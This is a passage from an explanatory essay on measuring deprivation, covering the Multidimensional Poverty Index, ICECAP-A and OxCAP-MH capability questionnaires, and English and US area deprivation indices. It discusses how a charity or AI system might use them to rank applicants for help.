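This is a problem when the index is used as a target. Suppose an agency can end undernourishment in one household. If it chooses C, *M*<sub>0</sub> falls to 0.167. If it chooses A, *M*<sub>0</sub> falls to 0.125, twice the improvement, because A drops below the cut-off and its lack of schooling no longer counts either. Solving any one of B's problems does not change *M*<sub>0</sub>. An AI system told to reduce *M*<sub>0</sub> as quickly as possible would therefore help A before C, although C has all of A's deprivations and more.

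The deprivation scores are a better guide than *M*<sub>0</sub> for ranking households, provided the system keeps the scores below the cut-off instead of replacing them with zeros. Ranked by score, the order is C, A, B, D. C certainly belongs ahead of A, but whether A belongs ahead of B depends entirely on the weights.

### Why the number of poor people rose in 2026

According to UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index*, published on 12 October 2026, 1.2 billion (18.9%) of the 6.3 billion people in the 108 countries it covers are poor. Of these poor people, more than half are children, and 616 million live in sub-Saharan Africa. The total has risen for the first time since the index began.

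UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that the number of people the index counts as poor has risen by 51.5 million since the previous update, on a like-for-like basis. Of that increase, 15.8 million came from updated population estimates for 95 countries that had no new survey, so that part of the rise is not evidence that more families there were going without.

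The other 35.7 million reflect changes in poverty rates, population and the indicators covered by each round of surveys. UNDP gives no figure for any of the three. Changes in coverage can matter a good deal for households near the cut-off. If a survey didn't measure nutrition, household A would have one recorded deprivation instead of two and would drop out of the count even if its members' nutrition hadn't improved.

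Some of the deterioration is real. Nigeria reduced poverty considerably in the 2010s, but both its poverty rate and its number of poor people have risen in the 2020s. In Angola and Zambia the rate fell while the number rose, because the population grew faster than poverty declined. Egypt, Nepal and Tajikistan reduced both. So a system that answers questions about world poverty should report the rise without implying that life got worse for all 51.5 million people. Anyone who tracks deprivation scores in case files has the same problem, and should keep the list of indicators fixed or recalculate the old scores whenever the list changes.

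### From a country to one person

These data are poorly suited to helping an assistant recognise which of its users are badly off. The latest figures in Our World in Data's *Share of population living in multidimensional poverty* (2026) date from 2014 to 2024, so a country's figure may describe conditions twelve years ago. The surveys are also samples, and any given user is very unlikely to be in one. UNDP publishes estimates for 1,360 regions within countries, but even if an assistant knows that 40% of a region's people are poor, it doesn't know whether a particular user is.

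If the user instead answers all the questions, the score would be up to date, but it would describe the household as a whole. If one son has finished six years of school, the index treats his sister, who left after two, as not deprived in schooling. Conversely, if the grandmother is 65 and undernourished because the others eat first, the index counts everyone in the household as deprived in nutrition, including those who eat first.

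The lines are very low by the standards of a rich country. None of the charity's three applicants is poor according to the index, assuming that they all finished primary school, that the children attend school and that nobody is undernourished or has lost a child. The man in the car has no electricity, toilet or running water, and if we generously count the car as inadequate housing, he scores 4/18, or 0.222. He doesn't count as deprived of assets because he owns a car. His chronic illness adds nothing, since the two health indicators cover only undernourishment and the deaths of children. The mother and children might score 1/18 for sharing a toilet, and the couple score zero until they lose their home.

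Alkire and Foster say that they and their colleagues chose the MPI's settings to capture acute poverty across developing countries with limited data, and that other settings could suit other purposes, including choosing whom to help. The charity could keep the method's six steps but use its own indicators, such as having nowhere safe to sleep or needing care that nobody provides.

An AI system would have one advantage over the statisticians. They need every fact about a household to come from one survey, while a caseworker's file already holds those facts together. But files have gaps, and if the software records a blank as 0, people who skip questions will look better off than they are. The applicants who find forms hardest may well skip the most. It is better for the system to show a range. An applicant with a score of 0.28 and one unanswered question worth 1/6 could be anywhere from 0.28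 to 0.44, which shows the caseworker that the question is worth asking.

The Individual Deprivation Measure was one response to the problem of differences within households. In 2009 a group led by the Australian National University, which included the International Women's Development Agency and parts of Oxfam, began a four-year project that involved thousands of participants at 18 sites in six countries. The researchers asked women and men how poverty should be defined and what would have to improve for people to get out of it. The resulting measure assesses each person separately on 15 dimensions, including violence, and grades the intensity of their poverty from 0 to 4. Several dimensions, such as time use, voice in the community and control over family planning, would make no sense for a household as a whole.

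In household B, for example, the woman may be the one who walks an hour for water while her husband never does. They get the same MPI score, but a measure based on asking each of them about their time can show the difference. Researchers later used the measure in Fiji, and in 2016 the Australian government funded further work to prepare it for worldwide use.

Asking each person separately is harder, though. An interviewer has to find every adult at home, and it may not be safe for a woman to talk about violence with her husband in the next room. The questions are also far more intrusive than questions about a roof. Anderson's complaint about demeaning enquiries therefore applies unless the help depends on the answers, as it does when a refuge asks about violence.

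### A child's death and a dirt floor

Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's research department, raised a serious objection to the MPI in the month of its launch. In *Guest Blog*, a post for Oxfam, Ravallion (2010) wrote that the index adds up "apples and oranges" whose relative price is unknown. Measures of consumption also add up very different things, but they use market prices as weights, and economic theory gives conditions under which those are the right weights. The MPI's weights have no comparable justification.

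In the post's example, a child's death has a weight of 1/6. A dirt floor, cooking with wood and having almost no possessions have a weight of 1/18 each, or 1/6 together. The index therefore gives the same deprivation score to a household where a child has died and one with a dirt floor, a wood fire and no radio or bicycle. Ravallion doubted that many people would accept this if they saw it spelled out.

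Ravallion also complained that better data exist on almost every component, but the MPI can't use them because they come from different surveys. He added that the living-standard items respond slowly to bad times, since a family that loses its income in a recession still has the same roof and fridge.

*Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion 2011) later extended the argument to rankings whose producers can choose the components and weights more or less freely. One alternative is a "dashboard", which gives a figure for each problem and no total. The Center for Global Development, reporting on a debate between Ravallion and Foster, describes another option, weighting the components by prices, or by estimated prices where no market exists.

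Alkire (2010) replied the day after the original post, in *The co-creator of the UN’s new Multidimensional Poverty Index defends her new baby*. She accepted that the weights are value judgements but argued that this is not a problem as long as everyone can see them, criticise them and recalculate the results. Illiteracy and early death have no prices, and a measure that leaves them out in effect gives them a weight of zero, which is also a value judgement.

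Alkire also argued that separate figures lose information about overlap. A statistic on schooling includes a self-made millionaire who never attended school, while the MPI leaves her out because she lacks nothing else. The MPI can also be broken down into its components. In Kenya, 96% of Masai and 88% of Somali were poor, but poor Masai were deprived on 62% of the weighted indicators and poor Somali on 67%. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives almost the same result, about 0.60 for the Masai and 0.59 for the Somali. But the Somali were worse off in education and child mortality, and the Masai in nutrition and living standards.

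Alkire and Foster make two points in their fuller reply. The first is that popular measures of income poverty also contain absurd trade-offs. If you take a large sum from the poorest person in a country and give a small part of it to someone just below the poverty line, so that they cross it, the headcount of poor people falls. Economists know this and still publish headcounts. That is true, but it shows only that other measures have a similar defect. The second point is that Ravallion's example depends on the MPI's particular weights, and the method allows any weights. This doesn't seem to me to answer the objection, because any fixed set of weights will make a child's death equal to some combination of lesser troubles.

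Alkire (2010), in *Multidimensional Poverty and its Discontents*, reports that the ranking of countries stays much the same when the weights change. The differences between millions of households average out at the country level, but a modest change in the weights would still move household B across the line.

Ravallion's dashboard suits a government that can set its health and housing budgets separately, but someone with a single flat to give still has to make trade-offs. A caseworker who picks a household from a dashboard has weighed illness against overcrowding without writing down how, and a language model that reads three files and picks one has done the same. For this kind of decision, published weights are better than hidden ones. The system should still list the deprivations next to each score, so that a person can notice when the score treats deprivations as equally serious in a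 way nobody would defend.

The charity should also drop the child mortality indicator. It is a reasonable sign of how dangerous life is for children in a population, but it fits badly in a decision about one family. A household whose child died four years and eleven months ago would lose a sixth of a point two months later, even if nothing else in its life had changed.

Another criticism, made by Permanyer and Riffe in *Multidimensional poverty measurement*, is that a simple count can't take account of how deprivations interact. Dirty water is worse for a family with an undernourished baby than for a family of healthy adults, but it adds 1/18 to each family's score. Alkire and Foster themselves quote an official commission's view that the effects of multiple disadvantages "far exceed the sum of their individual effects", and a deprivation score is such a sum. A designer can patch this by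 listing combinations that put a household at the top whatever its score, such as a serious illness and nowhere indoors to sleep. The list should be short, and the people who choose the weights should have to defend it too.

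## Measuring capabilities by questionnaire

A deprivation score records what people have, such as a toilet or six years of schooling. A capability is an opportunity, and the score doesn't record opportunities that people leave unused. If the man in the car eats alone every night, a survey of what he does won't show whether he has no friends or has friends he would rather not see.

*Can capabilities be self-reported?* (Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues, 2013) notes that most researchers have measured what people do as a rough sign of what they could do. ICECAP-A, a five-question form for adults, instead asks people what they are able to do. More than 290 studies had used it by September 2024, according to the University of Bristol's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

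*A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A* reports that the questionnaire's designers interviewed 36 people about what mattered in their lives and drew five *attributes* from the answers: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. They settled the wording in 18 more interviews. Each attribute has one question with four possible answers. For stability, people choose whether they are able to feel settled and secure in "all", "many" or "a few" areas of their lives, or in none. There are no questions about income, health or housing. *Assessing the validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure for adults with depression* explains that the designers left out income and health because they wanted to capture what people value rather than the things that make it possible.

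### Turning five answers into a score

To combine the answers, somebody has to decide whether having no love or friendship is worse than having no independence. *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument. Estimation of a UK General Population Tariff* (Flynn, Huynh and colleagues, 2013) bases this judgement on the choices of 413 adults in Britain. Each person saw 16 imaginary lives, each described by one level of every attribute, and picked the best and the worst thing about each life. Someone shown a life with full independence and no love might pick the independence as best and the lack of love as worst.

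The researchers then looked for the values that best explained these choices. If *v<sub>i</sub>* is the value of one feature of a life, their model makes the chance that a person picks it as the best of the five

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{\lambda v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{\lambda v_j}}$$

The values change sign for the worst feature. The factor *λ* represents how consistently a person chooses, which matters because someone who partly guesses can look like someone with weak preferences. Flynn and colleagues found one group of 216 people who cared most about attachment and another of 197 who cared most about stability, with autonomy close behind. They averaged the two groups' values and rescaled them so that the lowest answers add up to 0 and the highest to 1.

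| Attribute | Level 4 (full) | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 (none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability: feeling settled and secure | 0.2221 | 0.1915 | 0.1013 | −0.0008 |
| Attachment: love, friendship and support | 0.2276 | 0.1890 | 0.0964 | −0.0239 |
| Autonomy: being independent | 0.1881 | 0.1560 | 0.0836 | 0.0063 |
| Achievement: achieving and progressing | 0.1811 | 0.1588 | 0.0909 | 0.0210 |
| Enjoyment: enjoyment and pleasure | 0.1811 | 0.1540 | 0.0693 | −0.0026 |

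Suppose the man in the car can't feel settled in any area of his life (level 1), can have a little love and support (2), is independent in many things (3), can achieve in a few aspects of life (2) and can have a little enjoyment (2). His score is −0.0008 + 0.0964 + 0.1560 + 0.0909 + 0.0693, or 0.412.

Raising every answer from level 1 to level 2 adds 0.44, while raising every answer from level 3 to level 4 adds only 0.15. Flynn and colleagues take this to suggest that people would put more value on helping those with very little capability. This pattern resembles the prioritarian's flattening curve, but participants compared features of a single life and never chose between two people. The values therefore measure how much a gain is worth to someone and don't show whether the worse off should get extra priority.

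### Sufficient capability

A sufficiency view needs a threshold, and researchers have set one for ICECAP-A. Kinghorn and Afentou (2021), in *Eliciting a monetary threshold for a year of sufficient capability*, describe earlier work in which participants looked for a level of well-being at which a person could be "left" without a claim to publicly funded support. The resulting threshold was level 3 on all five attributes, which includes being settled in many areas of life and having quite a lot of love and support. Researchers who use this threshold rescale the values so that this state counts as 1 and improvements beyond it add no value.

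To judge whether someone has enough, the system should check each answer against level 3 and ignore the total score. The threshold state scores 0.849 on the original scale, but a person can score higher than that and still fall short on one attribute. For example, someone with full capability on four attributes and only a little enjoyment scores 0.888.

The threshold is also high. *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* (Al-Janabi, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reports that 120 of the 418 British adults surveyed could achieve and progress in only a few aspects of life or in none, so more than a quarter fell below the threshold on that attribute alone. The global poverty index would count none of the charity's applicants as poor, and this threshold would probably count all of them as lacking enough, so neither helps much in choosing which applicant should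 get the one flat.

### Longer questionnaires

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum prefers a single list of capabilities for every context, while Sen thinks lists should depend on context. Nussbaum's list has ten entries, including bodily health, emotions, play, relations with other species and control over one's environment. The economist Paul Anand and colleagues wrote survey questions to match it. Their questionnaire, OxCAP, has 64 items, according to *Measuring What Matters*. Later versions include OCAP-18, which has 18 items, and OxCAP-MH, which has 16 and is for people with mental illness.

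OxCAP-MH's extra questions are more specific, covering suitable accommodation, feeling safe, and the likelihood of assault and discrimination (*Comparison of capability and health-related quality of life instruments*). The charity could learn from ICECAP-A that the mother doesn't feel settled, but OxCAP-MH would give it a better idea why. The extra questions also seem to measure something that health questionnaires miss. When researchers tested a German version of OxCAP-MH in Austria, many of its items formed a group separate from the standard health questions (*Measuring broader wellbeing in mental health services*).

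The price is the respondent's time and privacy. Sixty-four questions are nearly thirteen times as many as five, and a person applying for a flat may not want to discuss assault with a stranger, let alone a program. The scoring of OxCAP-MH is also cruder. Each item gets from 1 to 5 points, and *Population normative data for OxCAP-MH capability scores* gives the formula:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{total} - 16}{80 - 16}$$

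Every step on every item is worth about 1.6 points, so a slightly better chance to appreciate nature counts for as much as slightly more suitable accommodation. Ravallion's complaint about a dirt floor and a child's death applies here too. A few of the specific questions whose answers the flat could change would be more useful to the charity than either full questionnaire.

### How far one person's score can be trusted

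Researchers can't check a capability score against the true figure, so they check whether it varies with things that ought to affect it. Al-Janabi and colleagues listed 97 expected links before analysing their survey and found 67 of them. They found 34 of the 55 links with social and economic circumstances, including most of those with income and employment. They found none of the expected links with local deprivation, perhaps because a neighbourhood's problems are a poor guide to those of any one resident. Capability scores also had a correlation of 0.54 with how often people felt they could do what they wanted in life, compared with 0.44 for a standard health questionnaire, the EQ-5D, and 0.30 for a question about happiness. Only the difference between the capability and happiness correlations was statistically clear.

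Individuals vary a great deal around these averages. In data that Ubels and Schlander (2023) analysed in *Measurement invariance and adapted preferences*, healthy people averaged 0.89 on ICECAP-A and people with arthritis 0.81. People with a high-school education averaged 0.79 and graduates 0.83, but the standard deviation within each education group was four or five times the gap between their averages.

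Individual scores also change for no apparent reason. In *Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population*, Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues (2014) had people complete ICECAP-A twice, two weeks apart. Of the 187 who said nothing had changed, 84% changed at least one answer. The figure for the EQ-5D was 38%, though that form has fewer answer options and many people gave the top answers both times. The *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between people, was 0.72 for ICECAP-A and 0.83 for the EQ-5D.

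We can turn this into a rough margin of error for one person. If *s* is the standard deviation of scores and *r* the intraclass correlation, the typical error is

$$s\sqrt{1-r}$$

If *s* is 0.19, as it is for women in Ubels and Schlander's data, the typical error is 0.10 for one person's score and about 0.14 for the difference between two people's scores. A system that put someone with 0.41 ahead of someone with 0.50 would be relying on a difference of 0.09, which is smaller than the typical error. Al-Janabi and colleagues consider the reliability acceptable for research, where errors average out over many people, but they would not average out for a charity with three applicants.

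The same problem limits how well the form can detect change. Ubels and Schlander report that ICECAP-A has proved responsive in several populations, so it can help to check whether a housing programme benefits its residents on average. But if the man moved into the flat and his stability rose from level 1 to level 2, his score would rise by only 0.10, which is about the size of the typical error.

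### People who get used to hardship

People unconsciously adjust what they want to what they can get. Philosophers call this *adaptive preferences*, and Sen saw it as a problem with reported well-being. ICECAP-A may have the same problem, because it also relies on what people report about themselves.

Suppose the man gets used to living in the car and now says he feels settled in a few areas of life and can have quite a lot of enjoyment. His score rises from 0.412 to 0.599. One of the couple, frightened of losing their home, answers 1 for stability, 3 for attachment and autonomy, and 2 for achievement and enjoyment, which gives 0.504. Although the man still lives in a car, he now counts as better off than someone who still has a home.

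Defenders of capability questionnaires reply that getting used to hardship distorts people's answers about their options less than their answers about their satisfaction. A man who no longer minds being alone may still know that he has nobody to see.

Two studies offer some evidence for this. Coast, Bailey and colleagues interviewed 33 hospice patients as they completed ICECAP-A and other forms (*Adaptation, acceptance and adaptive preferences in health and capability well-being measurement*). The patients had adapted their lives to their illness, but most were fully aware of what they had lost and still compared themselves with healthy people. Al-Janabi and colleagues asked 34 members of the public to think aloud while answering. One man who had to sit down every half hour reported no mobility problems on the health form, explaining, "I'm 77. I've got no complaints whatsoever." The researchers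 saw no such lowering of standards on ICECAP-A, although older people reinterpreted "achievement" to mean hobbies, family and health instead of careers.

I don't think this settles much about long-term poverty. Hospice patients can remember being well, while someone who has been poor since childhood may have no better life to compare theirs with. Reinterpreting achievement is harmless for a retired teacher who has taken up gardening, but someone who stopped looking for work because nobody would hire them might give the same answer.

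The questions are also less about options than they appear to be. The stability question asks whether people are able to *feel* settled. In the 2012 survey, answers to it were more strongly correlated with being unhappy (−0.48) than with any of three questions about freedom (at most 0.32). The same was true of attachment. Autonomy was more strongly correlated with freedom than with unhappiness, so it is probably the question least affected by mood.

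Adaptation could also affect the values assigned to each answer. These values come from the general public, so a resigned respondent can't change how much each answer counts. But Flynn and colleagues found that lonelier people put less weight on attachment, perhaps because they had learned to do without it or because people who care less about company end up with less of it. The survey can't separate these explanations. In *Happy with Your Capabilities?*, Himmler, van Exel and Brouwer (2020) instead derived values from people's reported well-being, a method that seems more exposed to adaptation.

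Ubels and Schlander looked for statistical signs of adaptation in ICECAP-A responses from thousands of people in five countries. They tested whether people with the same underlying level of capability answered each question the same way regardless of age, gender, education or health. The answers were similar enough to compare group averages, although the strictest version of the test failed for health. But they warn that passing the test doesn't rule out adaptation. If people with a long illness gave more positive answers to all five questions, the pattern across the questions could look normal, and their higher scores would look like the result of better lives.

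So asking about options probably reduces the problem without removing it. A system should also record facts that don't depend on anyone's expectations, such as where the man sleeps. If he says he feels settled but the file shows that he lives in a car, the caseworker should see both.

### What an AI system can borrow

An AI system can borrow the practice of asking people a few short questions about their options. "Is there anywhere else you could sleep this month?" is more informative than "How are you coping?" The first question also avoids some difficulties that people had with ICECAP-A. In the think-aloud interviews, 16 of 170 answers involved an error or a struggle. One man wondered whether "can have" love meant being worthy of it, and people disagreed about whether family commitments limited their independence. A good question therefore specifies the period and the constraints, such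 as what someone could do this month with the money and childcare they have now.

A system can't paraphrase the questions and claim a validated ICECAP-A score. The public valued particular descriptions, such as "quite a lot of love, friendship and support", and nobody knows what value they would have given to "some people I can call". Researchers who adapted the form for China changed "love/friendship" to "kindness" and then tested the new version. Even so, *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* used the British values because there were none for China. The University of Bristol has no approved script even for telephone interviews. It asks users to register and allows free use of the form only for non-commercial purposes.

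Inferring the answers from a conversation is worse still. The university says researchers need more evidence on how accurately relatives and paid carers can complete the form on someone's behalf, and a language model that has read a few messages knows much less about the person than they do.

With only five questions, one missing answer makes the score very uncertain. If the man skips the question about attachment, his score could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.54, so the system should show the caseworker his four answers and leave the score blank.

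## Scoring neighbourhoods for deprivation

An area index gives each neighbourhood a score that anyone can look up from an address, so nobody has to answer a questionnaire. This makes it tempting to use in an AI system that knows a user's postcode and little else about them.

In England, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) and its predecessors have scored areas for deprivation since the 1970s. The current indices, published in MHCLG's *English indices of deprivation 2025* (2025), rank 33,755 neighbourhoods of about 1,500 residents each from most to least deprived. An online tool gives the result for any postcode.

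### How England ranks its neighbourhoods

The statisticians start with 55 indicators, most of them from administrative records such as benefit claims, and group them into seven *domains*.

| Domain | Weight | Some of what goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 22.5% | People on means-tested benefits, with an income limit for those in work |
| Employment | 22.5% | Working-age people on benefits because of unemployment, illness, disability or caring duties |
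| Education | 13.5% | Exam results, school absence, adults with few qualifications or little English |
| Health | 13.5% | Early deaths, disability benefits, emergency hospital stays, mental illness |
| Crime | 9.3% | Violence, burglary, theft, anti-social behaviour |
| Barriers to housing and services | 9.3% | Travel times, overcrowding, unaffordable homes, homelessness |
| Living environment | 9.3% | Homes in poor condition, air pollution, noise, road accidents |

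Small areas produce erratic figures. A neighbourhood of 1,500 people might have two suicides one year and none the next, without any change in how people there are living. For most indicators, the statisticians therefore pull each area's figure towards the average for a larger group, usually similar neighbourhoods in the same district. MHCLG's *ID 2025 Technical Report* (2025) gives the formula:

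$$m^* = w\,m + (1-w)\,M, \qquad w = \frac{1/s^2}{1/s^2 + 1/t^2}$$

Here *m* is the area's own figure, *M* is the figure for the larger group, *s* is the standard error of *m*, and *t*<sup>2</sup> is the variance between areas in the group. For rates, all of these are on a log-odds scale. When an area's own figure is less reliable, *w* is smaller and the result depends more on other neighbourhoods.

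Next, the statisticians combine the indicators into one score per domain. The income and employment scores are proportions, so an income score of 0.38 means 38% of residents are income-deprived. The other five domains use measures such as exam marks, decibels and burglary rates, and their scores can't be read as a share of residents.

To put the domains on one scale, the statisticians rank all the areas on each domain and express the rank as a fraction *R*, which is close to 0 for the least deprived area and 1 for the most deprived. They then convert it into a score from 0 to 100:

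$$X = -23\,\ln\!\big(1 - R\,(1 - e^{-100/23})\big)$$

An area in the middle of the ranking scores about 16, and one more deprived than 90% of areas scores about 50, so the most deprived tenth takes up half the scale. The final index is the weighted sum of the seven converted scores, and the statisticians rank the areas again on that sum.

The conversion can change which of two areas ranks as more deprived. Suppose neighbourhood P is at the 75th percentile of deprivation on every domain, while neighbourhood Q is at the 99th on income and employment and the 25th on the others. If we averaged the percentiles using the official weights, P would score 75 and Q 58, so P would rank as more deprived. The converted scores reverse the order, giving Q 42.7 and P 31.0. MHCLG chose the constant 23 to limit how far a good result in one domain cancels a bad one in another. An area that is the most deprived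 on one domain and the least deprived on another of equal weight lands around the 90th percentile for the two combined, instead of the 50th, as it would with plain ranks.

The scores can only be used to rank neighbourhoods. A neighbourhood with a score of 60 is not twice as deprived as one with 30. The least deprived area in the country is also not necessarily the richest, because the index does not measure wealth. In Kensington and Chelsea, one of London's most expensive boroughs, 73% of neighbourhoods are in the most deprived tenth for living environment.

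The index is also a poor guide to who has nowhere safe to sleep, which is the charity's question. Its two homelessness indicators exist only for whole districts, so every neighbourhood in a district gets the same figures.

### Most poor people live somewhere else

The *ecological fallacy* is drawing conclusions about a person from figures for the area they live in. *The English Indices of Deprivation 2025* (Noble, McLennan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23.2% of people in England are income-deprived, compared with 55.1% in the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods and 47.9% in the most deprived fifth. Because neighbourhoods have roughly equal populations, we can estimate the errors a system would make if it treated everyone in those areas as poor and everyone else as not poor. The table gives the results per 1,000 people in England, of whom 232 are income-deprived.

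| | Most deprived tenth | Most deprived fifth |
|---|---|---|
| People living there | 100 | 200 |
| Income-deprived people living there | 55 | 96 |
| Income-deprived people living elsewhere | 177 | 136 |
| Exclusion error | 76% | 59% |
| Residents who are not income-deprived | 45 | 104 |
| Inclusion error | 45% | 52% |

About three quarters of income-deprived people live outside the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods, and nearly half of the people inside it are not income-deprived. The most deprived fifth still excludes most income-deprived people, and more than half of its residents are not income-deprived. Even in the most deprived 1% of neighbourhoods, about a third of residents are not income-deprived.

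Leaving out the noise and burglary figures and ranking areas on income alone hardly reduces these errors. In the tenth of areas with the most income deprivation, 56.2% of people are income-deprived, about one percentage point more than in the most deprived tenth on the full index. The errors arise because people with very different incomes live near each other.

The true errors could be larger, because the income domain leaves out almost everyone who doesn't claim a benefit. It would miss a man who sleeps in his car and has never applied for one.

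Neighbourhood scores are especially likely to miss poor people in the countryside. In rural England, 14.1% of people are income-deprived, but only 71 of 5,554 neighbourhoods (1.3%) are in the most deprived tenth. Even if everyone in those 71 were income-deprived, at least 90% of the rural poor would live outside them. They tend to live among better-off neighbours, and an index of areas is designed to find concentrations of poverty.

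American data support the same conclusion. *Area-level social determinants of health and individual-level social risks* reports on 1.33 million patients who visited a health care provider in 2021. It compared scores on three area indices between patients with and without social risks, a term that usually covers problems such as hunger or unstable housing, and found minimal differences. This matters because, according to Brown in *Assessing area level deprivation as a proxy for individual level social risks*, some health care organisations have considered using area scores instead of asking patients, since screening takes time and money.

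MHCLG itself lists identifying deprived people among the things its index cannot be used for.

### House prices and the Area Deprivation Index

Two indices are common in the United States. The *Area Deprivation Index* (ADI) combines 17 census measures of income, education, employment and housing. Gopal Singh developed it in 2003, and researchers at the University of Wisconsin publish a version online in the Neighborhood Atlas. It scores block groups, which have between 600 and 3,000 residents. The *Social Vulnerability Index* (SVI) is meant to find the communities most at risk in a natural disaster or disease outbreak. Medical Xpress (2023) notes that it therefore also covers age, health insurance, English proficiency and whether people live in mobile homes or group housing. A retirement community, for example, could rank high on vulnerability to a heatwave without being poor. Both indices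 include poverty and unemployment, but *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices* shows that other inputs differ, such as income, which the ADI measures as the family median and the SVI measures per head.

The Wisconsin version of the ADI became controversial in 2023. Edward Hannan and colleagues at the University at Albany found that it gave very low deprivation scores to parts of New York State with high poverty, high unemployment and little education. UAlbany's *Study Suggests Common Tool for Measuring Socioeconomic Disparities May be Flawed* explains that homes there were expensive, and that home values affected the score too much.

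Singh's method multiplies each measure by a weight and adds up the results. The measures must first be *standardised*, which means expressing each one as its distance from its average in standard deviations. The cause is that the Wisconsin researchers skipped this step and applied the weights to the raw figures, some of which are percentages and some dollars.

Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, rebuilt the index from census data to see how much this mattered. The rebuilt index correlated above 0.9999 with the published one, so it almost certainly reproduces the Wisconsin team's method. Petterson then took a value for each of the 17 measures at the 85th percentile of deprivation, and four of the measures illustrate the problem.

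| Measure | Value | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median home value | $96,800 | −0.0688 | −6,660 |
| Median income | $36,854 | −0.0977 | −3,601 |
| Share of people in poverty | 0.21 | 0.0977 | 0.02 |
| Share unemployed | 0.11 | 0.0806 | 0.01 |

Home value and income make up 98.8% of the total score, while the 13 measures that are not in dollars together make up less than 0.01%. On these figures, if a neighbourhood's poverty rate rose from 0% to 100%, a $1.42 increase in its median home value would cancel the effect on its score.

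Home values are an unreliable guide to deprivation in areas where most people rent, because the census figure covers only owner-occupied homes, and a few expensive houses can make a poor neighbourhood look well off. In the tenth of block groups with the fewest owners, the poverty rate averages 21%, yet the median home value averages about $350,000, compared with about $290,000 nationally.

Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, uses the ADI to decide which groups of health care providers get larger advance payments. It counts patients who live in block groups at or above the 85th percentile. No block group in Washington, DC, reaches that level on the published index, but when Petterson standardised the index, 85 of the city's 532 did. Standardising also raised the share of qualifying block groups from 1.5% to 16.0% in California and lowered it from 30% to 13.2%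 in Kansas. Nationally, only 54% of the block groups that qualify on the standardised index also qualify on the published one.

The index's maintainers had already replied to the earlier critics in *The Area Deprivation Index Is The Most Scientifically Validated Social Exposome* (Powell, Sheehy and Kind, 2023). They argued that a large body of research links the index to health, citing nearly 1,000 peer-reviewed articles, a count their centre has since raised to nearly 1,500. They dismissed the criticisms as "opinions without a well-validated and thoroughly evaluated alternative solution". In July 2023 they also released a new version with a correction for small samples. That correction addresses a different problem, and Petterson found that the new version still had a correlation of −0.94 with home values.

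The maintainers are right that the index predicts health. Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality*, compared eight measures using data on 2.8 million patients and found that the ADI was the most consistent predictor across different groups. Singh's version predicted most evenly across rural areas and racial and ethnic groups. But Petterson points out that almost any reasonable measure of deprivation will correlate with health, because the measures correlate with one another. Why an index works should matter to anyone who wants to know where people are worst off, even if it may not matter to an insurer forecasting hospital bills. An index that ranks a poor neighbourhood as comfortable because of its house prices has failed to identify deprivation there, however well it predicts illness elsewhere.

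The English method avoids this error because converting everything to ranks removes the units. But anyone who asks a language model to write code for a needs score should check for it. Multiplying each input by its weight for a typical case takes a few minutes and shows whether one or two inputs account for nearly the whole total.

### What a postcode can support

Area scores are useful for deciding where to offer something. If a charity delivers 1,000 leaflets about emergency housing to people at random across England, about 232 will reach someone who is income-deprived, compared with about 551 if it delivers them in the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods. The 449 people there who aren't income-deprived lose nothing by getting a leaflet, and people elsewhere can still apply. England's school funding formula similarly uses the index's figures on child poverty in small areas to help determine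 how much money schools get.

Even here, someone has to decide what kind of deprivation the service should address. Noble and colleagues compare two coastal districts, Torridge in Devon and Swale in Kent. By the average rank of their neighbourhoods, Torridge is the 54th most deprived district in England and Swale the 59th. But Torridge has no neighbourhoods in the most deprived tenth, while Swale has some very deprived ones and more income-deprived people overall. A mobile service that visits every village might start in Torridge, but a single advice centre would probably reach more people in need in Swale.

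Deciding how to treat one person is different, because someone who is misjudged may have no way to correct the error. Suppose an assistant knows that a user lives in the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods, and answers a question about savings by explaining food banks. In about 45% of such cases, it has misjudged the user's income. A user with no money who asked the same question from a less deprived neighbourhood would not be told about food banks.

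A defender of postcodes could reply that a 55% chance of being income-deprived is still much more informative than the national 23%, and that doctors use this kind of background information all the time. That is a fair point about users in the most deprived areas. But for everyone else, the chance falls only from 23% to about 20%, so the assistant has learned almost nothing about nine tenths of its users. A doctor also goes on to examine the patient. An assistant can ask what the user can afford, or mention in a sentence who qualifies for help, and either is more reliable than a guess from the address. (Guessing from an address can also amount to stereotyping, even when the odds are right.)

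An approximate location is even weaker evidence. In Birmingham, 41.7% of people are income-deprived, and 282 of the city's 659 neighbourhoods are in the most deprived tenth. An assistant that knows only the city can't tell whether a user lives in one of those 282. It can still give the right council's phone number or the address of the nearest advice centre without assuming anything about the user's income.

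The charity's three applicants show that an address may have little to do with someone's situation. The man in the car has no postcode, though his file may still list his old one. The mother's postcode is her relative's, and the couple's will be out of date next month. If the software fills in a missing income with the area average, it will give the man the average income of his old neighbourhood. The charity should keep area scores out of the applicants' files and use them to decide where to advertise the next flat.

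## Ranking people when the measures disagree

In the poverty-index example, household A is short of food and schooling, while household B has five problems with its living standards, including a dirt floor and water an hour away. The global index gives A the higher deprivation score, but a modest change in its weights would give B the higher score. Both scores would be calculated correctly. The rankings differ because the weights reflect different judgments about how bad hunger is compared with a dirt floor, and no survey of what people have can show which judgment is right.

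This is the *index problem*. A currency made up of several goods gives each person several numbers, and a ranking needs one.

### Why theory does not supply the weights

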